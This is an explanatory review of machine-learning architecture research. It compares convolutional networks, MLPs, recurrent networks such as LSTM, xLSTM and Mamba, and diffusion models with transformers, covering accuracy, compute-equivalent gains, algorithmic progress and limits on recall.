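In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modified a ResNet step by step towards Swin's design, without adding attention, and called the result ConvNeXt. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent after each step, for the small ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-200. A channel is one entry in the vector that the network holds at each position.

| Change | Small | Large |
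|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Newer training recipe | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| Layers redistributed among the four stages (large network also widened) | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| Image cut into patches at the input | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| Each filter covers a single channel | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| More channels | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| Blocks widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| Filters moved to the start of each block | 79.9 | 82.0 |
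| Filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Smoother activation function | 80.6 | 82.2 |
| One activation function per block | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| The transformer's type of normalisation | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| Separate layers for lowering the resolution (ConvNeXt) | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| Swin, for comparison | 81.3 | 83.5 |

The newer training recipe used 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a different rule for adjusting the parameters, and heavier alteration of the training pictures, such as blending two photographs into one. These changes left the network's design unchanged and produced 2.7 of the 5.8 points gained at the small size and 2.9 of the 5.4 gained at the large one. The design changes produced the rest, with about 10% more computation per image at the small size.

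Larger filters, which seem the obvious substitute for attention's wide view, added little accuracy. Liu and colleagues moved the filters within the block to reduce the computation that large filters need. This lowered the small network's accuracy by 0.7 points, and enlarging the filters restored it. Using fewer activation functions helped more. These figures depend on the order in which the changes were made. For instance, the transformer's type of normalisation gives poor results in an original ResNet but helped slightly after the earlier changes.

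ConvNeXt also did well in tests outside this series. After pretraining on 14 million images, a large version scored 87.5% on ImageNet, while a similar-sized Swin scored 87.3%. ConvNeXt was also 0.9 points ahead at detecting objects and 0.2 points ahead at labelling every pixel in a scene. On an Nvidia A100 chip, ConvNeXt models ran up to 49% faster than Swin models. Every design change came from vision transformers, but Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work on convolutional networks had already explored each one separately. They did not test models that combine images with text, where they thought attention might be preferable.

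### How much belongs to the training recipe

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only how the ResNet-50 was trained. Using four V100 graphics chips, they reached 78.1% accuracy on ImageNet in 15 hours, 79.8% in 55 hours and 80.4% in 110 hours. The standard published model scored 76.1%.

This shrinks the transformer's apparent lead. The small Swin is 5.2 points better than the published ResNet-50, but 1.5 points better than the 55-hour version, which also trained for 300 passes. A researcher who compares a new design with an old published score therefore credits the design with gains that come partly from the training recipe.

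Training both networks with the same recipe does not fully solve the problem. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for the ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, and then tried each network with each recipe:

| Recipe tuned for | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Either network can score higher, depending on the training recipe. The ResNet's lead in the first row is also small compared with the effect of chance. Its accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0% over 100 runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The fairest comparison gives each network its own best recipe, and the transformer then leads by half a percentage point. Tuning also raised DeiT-S above its published 79.8%, so ConvNeXt's small lead over Swin's published score may come partly from training.

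Gains from a training recipe can also shrink on other datasets. Wightman and colleagues' best ResNet-50 beat the standard version by 4.3 points on ImageNet, but by at most 0.7 points when adapted to five other image collections. But *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes evidence from outside ImageNet that training matters more than architecture. In a 2024 study, Conwell and colleagues compared image networks with activity in the human visual system. Convolutional networks and vision transformers matched the brain data about equally well when trained the same way, and the training objective and choice of images had more influence than the architecture.

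### Convolutional networks at large scale

ConvNeXt's largest model had 350 million parameters, which left open whether convolution would fall behind with much more data and compute. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, noted that many studies favouring ViTs had compared them with the original ResNet. They instead used NFNets, a purely convolutional family from 2021, without changing the architecture. They pretrained these networks on about four billion labelled images, each for between 400 and 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Loss fell steadily as compute increased, following the same kind of curve as in language models.

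| Model | Type | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Changing how the NFNet was fine-tuned on ImageNet raised its accuracy to 90.4%. This is strong evidence that the two architectures are redundant for labelling photographs at this scale, but the comparison was not fully controlled. Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from earlier papers, which used a slightly smaller collection of images, and estimated the transformers' compute. The NFNets were also optimised for the TPU-v4 and did less well on other chips. ImageNet was the only final test, and differences between models are hard to detect when scores are around 90%.

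There is also some evidence that attention saves compute. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and nearly matched an earlier NFNet while using half the training time and half the parameters. But the paper compared whole systems, so the saving may not come from attention alone.

Researchers still used both convolutional networks and transformers in 2025 and 2026. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that convolutional networks with large filters and modern training recovered much of the transformer's advantage, but notes that most comparisons rely on ImageNet and only occasionally include other tasks. *VisionHOPE* (2026) counts MambaOut among the designs that remain competitive. MambaOut, a 2025 network, removes the state-space part from Mamba blocks and keeps the convolutions. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of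 VEEV Infection* (2026) tested a method for detecting virus-infected cells using three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and one other) and a vision transformer (ViT).

Vision-language models usually process images with a ViT, but another network may work better. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared image networks with equal ImageNet pretraining by swapping them into the same vision-language model. VMamba, a state-space design, did better overall than a ViT and two hybrids. Developers usually start from networks pretrained on far more data than ImageNet, so this result may not carry over to their products.

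The effects of design and training are still easy to confuse. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) compares its network with widely used models as their developers released them, so the networks differ in training as well as design. It avoids this problem when comparing alternatives to full attention, because every network in that comparison was trained on the same data, with a similar number of parameters and the same larger model as a teacher.

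### Networks with neither attention nor convolution

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) removed both convolution and attention. It used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each with two layers of weights and a simple nonlinear function between them. Mixer represents an image as a table with a row for each patch and a column for each channel. One MLP processes each row separately, like the transformer's position-wise layer. Another processes each column, which moves information between patches. Mixer's weights for combining patches stay fixed after training, whereas attention calculates new ones for every image.

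When Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer on ImageNet alone, it scored 76.4%, about three points behind a similar ViT, because it memorised its training images more. The gap shrank to 1.2 points with 14 million pretraining images and to 0.6 with 300 million, where Mixer needed less than half the ViT's pretraining time. The models grew along with the data, so the extra images may not explain all the improvement.

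Hanxiao Liu and others at Google improved on this with gMLP, which they introduced in *Pay Attention to MLPs*. It splits the channels into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and uses one to control the other:

s(Z) = Z₁ ⊙ (WZ₂ + b)

W is a grid of learned weights that sets how much each position takes from every other position. At the start of training W is close to zero and b is one, so the layer begins by processing each position alone and gradually learns to mix them. In *Pay Attention to MLPs*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021) report 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.8% for a DeiT of similar size and 77.3% for a Mixer they trained. In the trained network, each patch drew mostly on its neighbours, in much the same pattern across the image, which means the network had more or less learned to do convolution.

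They also trained gMLP on text by having it fill in hidden words, the method used to train the transformer BERT. The table's last three columns give scores for judging whether a sentence is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Sentiment | Inference | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
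| BERT, retrained | 336 | 3.35 | 94.3 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| gMLP | 365 | 3.32 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 78.3 |
| gMLP, larger | 941 | 2.89 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| gMLP with a little attention | 316 | 3.19 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |

gMLP predicted hidden words slightly better than BERT but was worse at the two tasks that involve matching one piece of text with another. It needed nearly three times BERT's parameters to overtake it on both. Adding one small attention unit to each block worked better and cost far less. These tests covered passages of up to 512 tokens and did not include writing text. The size of W also ties the network to a fixed input length, a drawback that *Visual Attention Network* (2022) points out for images. The gating idea survives in small systems such as *VeloxNet* (2026), an image classifier for embedded devices.

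### Convolution for text

By 2021 most pretrained language models were transformers, so it was hard to tell how much of their success came from pretraining. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) gave convolutional networks and transformers the same pretraining, at about 230 million parameters. The best convolutional network beat the transformer on six of seven classification tasks, often by less than a point. Pretraining helped the convolutional networks about as much as it helped the transformer. On sorting questions by type, for instance, it added 11 to 16 points to every network's score. Earlier comparisons between pretrained transformers and older networks without pretraining had therefore mixed the effect of the architecture with the effect of pretraining.

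But the convolutional networks scored lower than the transformers on tasks with two pieces of text. They scored around 70 on answering questions about a passage, compared with around 90 for the transformers, and about 75% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 84%. Adding a single layer of attention between the two texts raised the 75% to 83%. Even without that layer, the networks used some attention, because Tay and colleagues had kept it in the link between the half that processes the input and the half that produces the output.

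Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, tried to replace attention completely in models that predict the next token. Hyena's filters are as long as the text, and a small network generates their values from the position, so longer filters do not need more parameters. The layer computes three vectors v, x¹ and x² from the input at each position and alternates convolution (∗) with multiplication:

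y = x² ⊙ (h² ∗ (x¹ ⊙ (h¹ ∗ v)))

The filters h¹ and h² are fixed after training, but the multiplications let the current text influence what passes through. A standard fast algorithm for convolution keeps the computation nearly proportional to the text's length.

With 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 using 3.93 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while a GPT-style transformer reached 9.1 using 4.77 × 10¹⁹. Hyena was about 100 times faster than optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens. The language models Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest known training run has used about ten million times as much compute as the 355-million-parameter Hyena run.

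Similar perplexity again hid a weakness. *Zoology* (2023) trained gated convolutions, the family that includes Hyena, and attention models, at sizes from 70 to 360 million parameters. The convolutions predicted text less well, and 82% of the difference came from tokens that required recalling an association from earlier in the text, such as the surname that had followed a first name. The usual laboratory test had missed this problem because the convolutions could solve its artificial version of the task perfectly.

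Later models mostly kept convolution and added some attention. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes small language models made mostly of short convolutions, with a few attention layers for long-range retrieval. With those layers in place, adding state-space layers or long convolutions brought no further benefit. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) scaled Hyena's successors to 40 billion parameters and over nine trillion tokens in Evo 2, a model of DNA. This shows that convolution can work in very large models, but not that it can replace attention in models of ordinary language.

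### Text diffusion keeps the transformer

Most text diffusion models change the training method and keep the architecture, though they are sometimes listed with attention-free networks. LLaDA, described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), uses a transformer. During training, the program picks a random fraction t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily from left to right. LLaDA's success is therefore evidence that next-token prediction has a substitute, but it doesn't show whether attention has one.

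By 2025, diffusion language models looked close to autoregressive ones on task scores. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA, with eight billion parameters, had accuracy comparable to that of Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on 15 standard tasks and surpassed GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order. But *LLaDA-V* (2025), which adds images to LLaDA, calls its language performance slightly inferior to Llama 3's. By the end of that year, Bie, Cao and colleagues had scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (2025).

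Diffusion lags behind next-token prediction in training efficiency. In 2025 Nie and colleagues estimated that masked diffusion needed 16 times the compute of next-token prediction to predict text equally well. Studies from 2026 put two other kinds of text diffusion at 20 and 23 times. Wang and colleagues have since substantially lowered the figure for masked diffusion. They also cite work in which masked diffusion eventually overtakes next-token prediction when text is scarce and both kinds of model train on the same data many times.

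## How large the gap was, and how it changes with computing power

A figure such as the 16-fold training compute that text diffusion needs compares two methods at a single scale. It applies to larger models only if the ratio stays the same as compute grows. The gap between the original LSTM and the transformer seems to widen with compute, but xLSTM, a modernised version, has kept pace with the transformer at every scale its developers have tried.

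### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same result. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute instead of a single number. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C).

The behaviour of f depends on how quickly each method improves. Part of the loss is irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would sometimes be surprised. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as compute grows. Suppose that it equals A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·D^(−b) for the new one, where C and D are the compute that each method uses. They reach the same loss when

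A·C^(−a) = B·D^(−b)

Solving for D gives

D = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

and the gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

f(C) = C/D = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain grows as C^(1 − a/b).

For example, suppose a = 0.06 and b = 0.08, and both methods have a reducible loss of 5 at 10¹² FLOP. The gain then grows as C^0.25.

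| Compute for the old method | Reducible loss | Compute for the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.88 | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.66 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 100 |

The gain rises tenfold between the two rows, even though neither method changes. Below 10¹² FLOP the old method would be better, so a researcher with a tiny compute budget could reasonably reject the new one. The gain is very sensitive to the exponents. If a were 0.07 with the same starting point, the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP would be 10 instead of 100. If the old method stopped improving altogether, no amount of compute would let it catch up.

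### The original LSTM against the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues used this definition to measure how far the LSTM lagged behind the transformer. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a collection of web text, in passages of 128 tokens. The transformers had modern components, while the LSTMs mostly followed a recipe that Melis and colleagues published in 2017.

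The LSTM had only one layer, but a two-layer version did worse at every size. Gundlach and colleagues also tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each design. They left out dropout, a part of the 2017 recipe that randomly switches off connections during training, which lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times to reach 4.4. Those losses are 3.4 and 2.5 above the estimated irreducible loss of 1.9. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the gap grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is compute, and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a gap of about 77 times.

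Later refinements of the transformer barely changed how it scales. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing four of them: changes to the activation function, the normalisation, the way the network marks position, and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Together the four refinements reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although measuring them one at a time and multiplying the results had suggested 3.55. Based on the fitted exponents, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply the gap between the two transformers by about 1.8, and the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer by about 48.

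Gundlach and colleagues found one other large gain that depends on scale, and it came from how compute is divided between model size and training text, not from architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to model size, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. This correction saves little compute at around 10²⁰ FLOP but much more in the largest runs.

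### How firm the LSTM figures are

The experiments were small, with final runs that took three days on eight V100 chips. Even the gap of 29 appears to involve some extrapolation. Training the largest LSTM would have taken about 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token and the study's 40 tokens per parameter, but the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4.

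Extrapolating further makes the uncertainty very large. Counting all the improvements they studied, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods of 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute then in use. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with both curves matching the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, mostly accepts that the transformer's advantage depends on scale. But he objects to extrapolating from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, partly because the way the advantage depends on scale could itself change at larger scales.

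Better settings might also narrow the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. In their runs, training corrections for the LSTM went back through only 32 tokens, which makes it hard to learn connections over longer distances. But the short passages may have helped the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on tokens late in a passage.

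Earlier studies reached different results on whether architecture changes the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers for speech improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who varied the amount of training data and found little difference between several designs, including a hybrid of LSTM and transformer. The widening gap is plausible and has some independent support, but the multiple for large models is a rough guess.

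### Earlier estimates of the transformer's gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 instead of running training experiments of this kind. They fitted a formula in which better algorithms act like extra parameters and data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their median estimate of the gain from the transformer was 7.2 times, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues cite this study for a gain of 60 times, which is outside that range.

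The formula assumes that an improvement is worth the same multiple at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could differ, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. Published results were too noisy to show whether the gains depended on scale, so controlled experiments are worth running even if they have to be small.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the transformer's efficiency gain at 20 to 50 times. They calculated this from the translation results in Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 paper and ran no new comparison with older designs. The lower figure compares 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the smaller transformer with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for an earlier system. The upper one compares 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the larger transformer with 1.2 × 10²¹. In both cases the earlier system was an ensemble of convolutional models, so its total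 includes the computing used to train several networks. The gain would probably be smaller against a single convolutional model, and the range is weak evidence about the gain over LSTMs.

Sanderson and colleagues expected the transformer's gain to depend on compute. They write that its benefits appear mainly in larger models, and cite Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs are more efficient at small sizes. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the gain did depend on compute in text models, though the transformer was already ahead at the smallest scale they compared.

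### A rebuilt LSTM at larger scales

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* draws on 672 training runs, 292 with transformers and 380 with xLSTM. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The transformers followed the design of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens.

xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The likely reason is that its mixer is cheaper. For both designs, the best models at each budget fell close to a single line relating loss to the number of parameters. At a given budget the best xLSTM was larger, because it spent less on moving information between positions and could use the savings for more layers or longer vectors. The advantage should therefore grow with text length, and it did across the three lengths in the study (2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens).

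xLSTM was also faster in use. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it produced the first token of its answer in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. For the tokens after that, the largest xLSTM was faster than the smallest transformer. These timings come from a single chip, whereas companies serve large models on many chips at once.

The paper's fitted exponents do not quite support its conclusion that xLSTM "outscales" the transformer. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer, so the transformer improved slightly faster from a worse starting point. These fits do not subtract an irreducible loss, so the exponents are not comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' figures. If the difference were real and persisted up to the largest known training run, xLSTM's lead would shrink by about 40%, and any lead of less than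 about 1.7 times would disappear. At other ratios of tokens to parameters, the exponents were even closer. The safest reading is that the two designs improve at about the same rate over the range in the study.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

| | Gundlach and colleagues | *xLSTM Scaling Laws* |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | LSTM with a 2017 recipe | xLSTM |
| Largest recurrent model | 20.5 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
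| Training compute | Up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Length of passages | 128 tokens | Mostly 8,192 tokens |
| Result | LSTM needs 7.9 to 29 times the transformer's compute | xLSTM has lower loss at every budget |

Gundlach and colleagues measured the LSTM much as it was when the transformer appeared, and deliberately left out later versions, including xLSTM. Their fitted curves imply that an original LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP would only match a transformer trained with roughly 200 times less compute. At 10²¹ FLOP, xLSTM is slightly ahead of the transformer. The studies used different data and text lengths, and the factor of 200 is an extrapolation, but together they suggest that the xLSTM redesign removed nearly all of the original gap in loss.

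Whether recurrent networks were redundant with transformers therefore changed over time. In 2017, the available recurrent network was a poor substitute, and the gap widened with more compute. By 2025, a newer recurrent network, xLSTM, matched a standard transformer on loss at up to seven billion parameters. Shen and colleagues (2024), whom the xLSTM study cites, had already found that several other designs with linear cost scaled about as well as transformers, so the result does not rest on xLSTM alone.

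There are still reasons to doubt the xLSTM study's results. Three of its five authors list an affiliation with NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, and both designs were trained with a recipe derived from xLSTM's. Wightman and colleagues' experiments with image networks showed that a recipe tuned for one design can determine which performs better when the two are close. However, the xLSTM study adjusted learning rates for both designs, and its transformers followed almost the same rule for the best model size as those in an independent study by Porian and colleagues.

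The transformer in the comparison was also simpler than those at the frontier. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which replaces the position-wise layer with many alternative subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. This makes a model much larger without a proportional increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with much higher estimates, 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰, both growing with scale. A plain xLSTM would be less efficient than a transformer with an advantage of that size. But xLSTM also has position-wise layers and could probably use experts in the same way, so leaving them out should have little effect on the comparison of mixers. The study did not test this or include hybrids of xLSTM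 and attention.

The xLSTM comparison also covers only loss, which can hide failures to recall exact details. No one has established whether gains on practical tasks grow with compute as gains in loss do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from test scores. It assumes the gain is the same at every scale and leaves measuring any variation with scale to future work.

### How much has changed since the transformer

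Steven Byrnes, who also wrote *Foom and Doom 1*, argues that gains as large as the factor of 77 or more attributed to the transformer are rare. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, he estimated that the efficiency of core learning algorithms has probably grown less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate covers changes to architecture and to the rules for adjusting parameters. It excludes the transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it, including the Chinchilla correction.

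Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues and gets the figure by multiplying rough guesses. He estimates that mixtures of experts contribute a factor of two or three, a handful of other refinements less than 1.5, and techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not test perhaps another two. He says he is far from an expert on the subject.

Byrnes checks his estimate against nanochat, a small open project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for about $73 of computing. The original cost about $43,000, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better data. This split is possible, but he chose the factors to fit the total, so it shows only that his estimate is consistent with this case.

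Readers raised several objections. One reader pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and listed techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Muon, one of these techniques, is a newer rule for adjusting parameters and might alone provide a factor of two. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023. In response to the objection, Byrnes raised his estimate to ten times, from between three and five.

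Another reader thought the experiments were too small to detect improvements that matter mainly in large models. Byrnes conceded that his accounting probably contains minor inaccuracies, but the reader answered that the errors could be large. The estimates that Forethought cites for mixtures of experts strengthen this objection, since a 20-fold gain alone would exceed Byrnes's total. The retro transformer is some evidence for Byrnes's view, because its exponent was so close to the modern transformer's, but it did not include a mixture of experts.

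A third objection is that Byrnes leaves out training models to reason through problems by rewarding correct answers, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. One commenter argued that this training counts as efficiency because a smaller model can now do what a larger one could not. Byrnes agrees that it matters but puts it in a separate category, along with better data and methods for handling long texts.

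Broader definitions of algorithmic progress give much higher rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a rate of 16× to 60× per year from how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's essay gives a rough guess of 10× per year, with a likely range of 2× to 50×. Both figures include training after pretraining, and Epoch AI's explicitly counts better data.

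Ho finds his own estimate of 10 times a year hard to explain by changes in design. That rate would amount to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar architectures. He attributes much of the difference to better data and to improvements whose value grows with compute. His estimate can therefore be right even if, as Byrnes argues, few changes to the core algorithm since 2018 have mattered much.

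## What a fixed-size memory cannot do

xLSTM matched the transformer on average loss, but that average hides differences in ability. Purely recurrent models are weak at reproducing exact text from earlier in the input. Transformers have a different weakness, which is keeping track of something that changes step by step.

### How an average hides a difference

*Zoology* compared a transformer with an early RWKV model, each with roughly 360 million parameters. The paper separated out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training.

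| Tokens | Share of text | Transformer's loss | RWKV's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated, uncommon pair | 6.4% | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| All others | 93.6% | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| Average | 100% | 2.25 | 2.28 |

On the repeated pairs, the transformer typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%, and RWKV gave it about 26%. The averages still differ by only 0.03.

In newer models, the average difference can disappear. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, examined a transformer and a recurrent Gated DeltaNet model without attention, each with one billion parameters. Late in training, their average losses were about equal. But the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, and lower on nouns, verbs and similar words that did not repeat earlier text.

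### The counting argument

If a recurrent network's state is a 128 by 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers, it holds 262,144 bits and can take at most 2^262,144 different values. If the network is asked to repeat L random tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, each token takes 16 bits to specify, so there are 2^(16L) possible texts.

After reading the text, the network has only its state to work from. If two texts leave it in the same state, it gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. To copy every text correctly, it needs a different state for each:

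2^(16L) ≤ 2^262,144, so L ≤ 16,384

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Repeat After Me*. The share of random texts that such a network can copy is at most the number of states its memory can take divided by the number of possible texts. For texts of 16,385 tokens, one more than the limit, the best possible success rate is 1 in 65,536. The bound does not depend on the update rule, the number of parameters or the training, so a better recurrence cannot exceed it. Attention avoids the limit because it stores keys and values for every token, so its memory grows with the text.

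Ordinary text is easier to store than random tokens because it is partly predictable. At a loss of 2.1, a token of text carries about 3 bits of new information, compared with 16 for a random token, so an ideal compressor could fit about five times as many tokens of text into the same state.

Real models also have many state matrices. A layer usually contains several heads, which are copies of the mixer that run side by side, each with its own state. With 32 heads per layer and 24 layers, the total is about 201 million bits, enough for 12.6 million random tokens. This is still small compared with the memory attention uses. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one of its Gated DeltaNet layers needs about 1 MiB of memory however long the text is, while a full attention layer needs 512 MiB for 32,000 tokens.

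The usable capacity is much smaller. Exact retrieval from linear attention needs perpendicular keys, and a 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 of them. One matrix can therefore store 128 arbitrary pairs exactly, not 16,384. Beyond that, the retrieved values start to mix, though the network can often still identify the right token if the mixing is slight. The state also has to carry the topic, the grammar and anything else that might matter later, and the network usually can't predict what it will have to look up.

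*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model with 56 layers, each with a state of about one million numbers. At 16 bits per number, the layers' combined state could in principle hold more than 50 million random tokens, but the model began to get phone numbers wrong in lists of about 500 tokens. The counting argument proves that a limit exists, but that limit is too high to explain failures this early. Better update rules or training might therefore reduce them.

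### Copying and lookup tests from 2023 and 2024

The best-known tests of recall used early designs such as Mamba and Hyena, so their results are partly out of date. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters, along with a smaller LSTM, to copy random strings of letters. For strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and the LSTM never learned the task. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. As the strings grew longer than that, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while a transformer with a specially designed method of marking position remained nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

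The transformer found where the last few letters had occurred before and copied the letter that came next. When Jelassi and colleagues put the same run of five or more letters in two places, the transformer's accuracy fell, as one would expect from this method.

Among models already trained on ordinary text, Mamba models predicted text slightly better than Pythia transformers of similar size, but were worse at finding a number in a phone book. When the phone book had at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. In a related lookup task, Mamba did well when the item to look for came before the text, because it could then ignore everything that did not match.

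*Zoology* tested whether models could do several lookups in one input. A typical input lists pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", and the model must then give the values of A, C and B. Two-layer attention models solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens with vectors of only 64 numbers. Hyena, an early RWKV and similar networks generally needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the text had tokens to exceed 90% accuracy. The problem also appeared in larger models trained on ordinary text. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted repeated pairs better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

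Waleffe and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which they trained models with about eight billion parameters on the same data and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent when the prompt included five worked examples. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Picking a letter, 1.1 trillion training tokens | Scoring each answer's text, 1.1 trillion | Picking a letter, 3.5 trillion |
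|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3 | 39.2 | 50.1 |
| Mamba | 28.0 | 39.3 | – |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 48.7 |
| Mamba-2 with some attention | – | – | 53.6 |

The Mamba models had learned about as much as the transformer, since they did equally well when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. They had trouble matching the right answer to its letter, and more training nearly removed this problem. More training did not fix their failure on the phone book task. The transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, the length used in training, while Mamba-2 still failed beyond about 500 tokens. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

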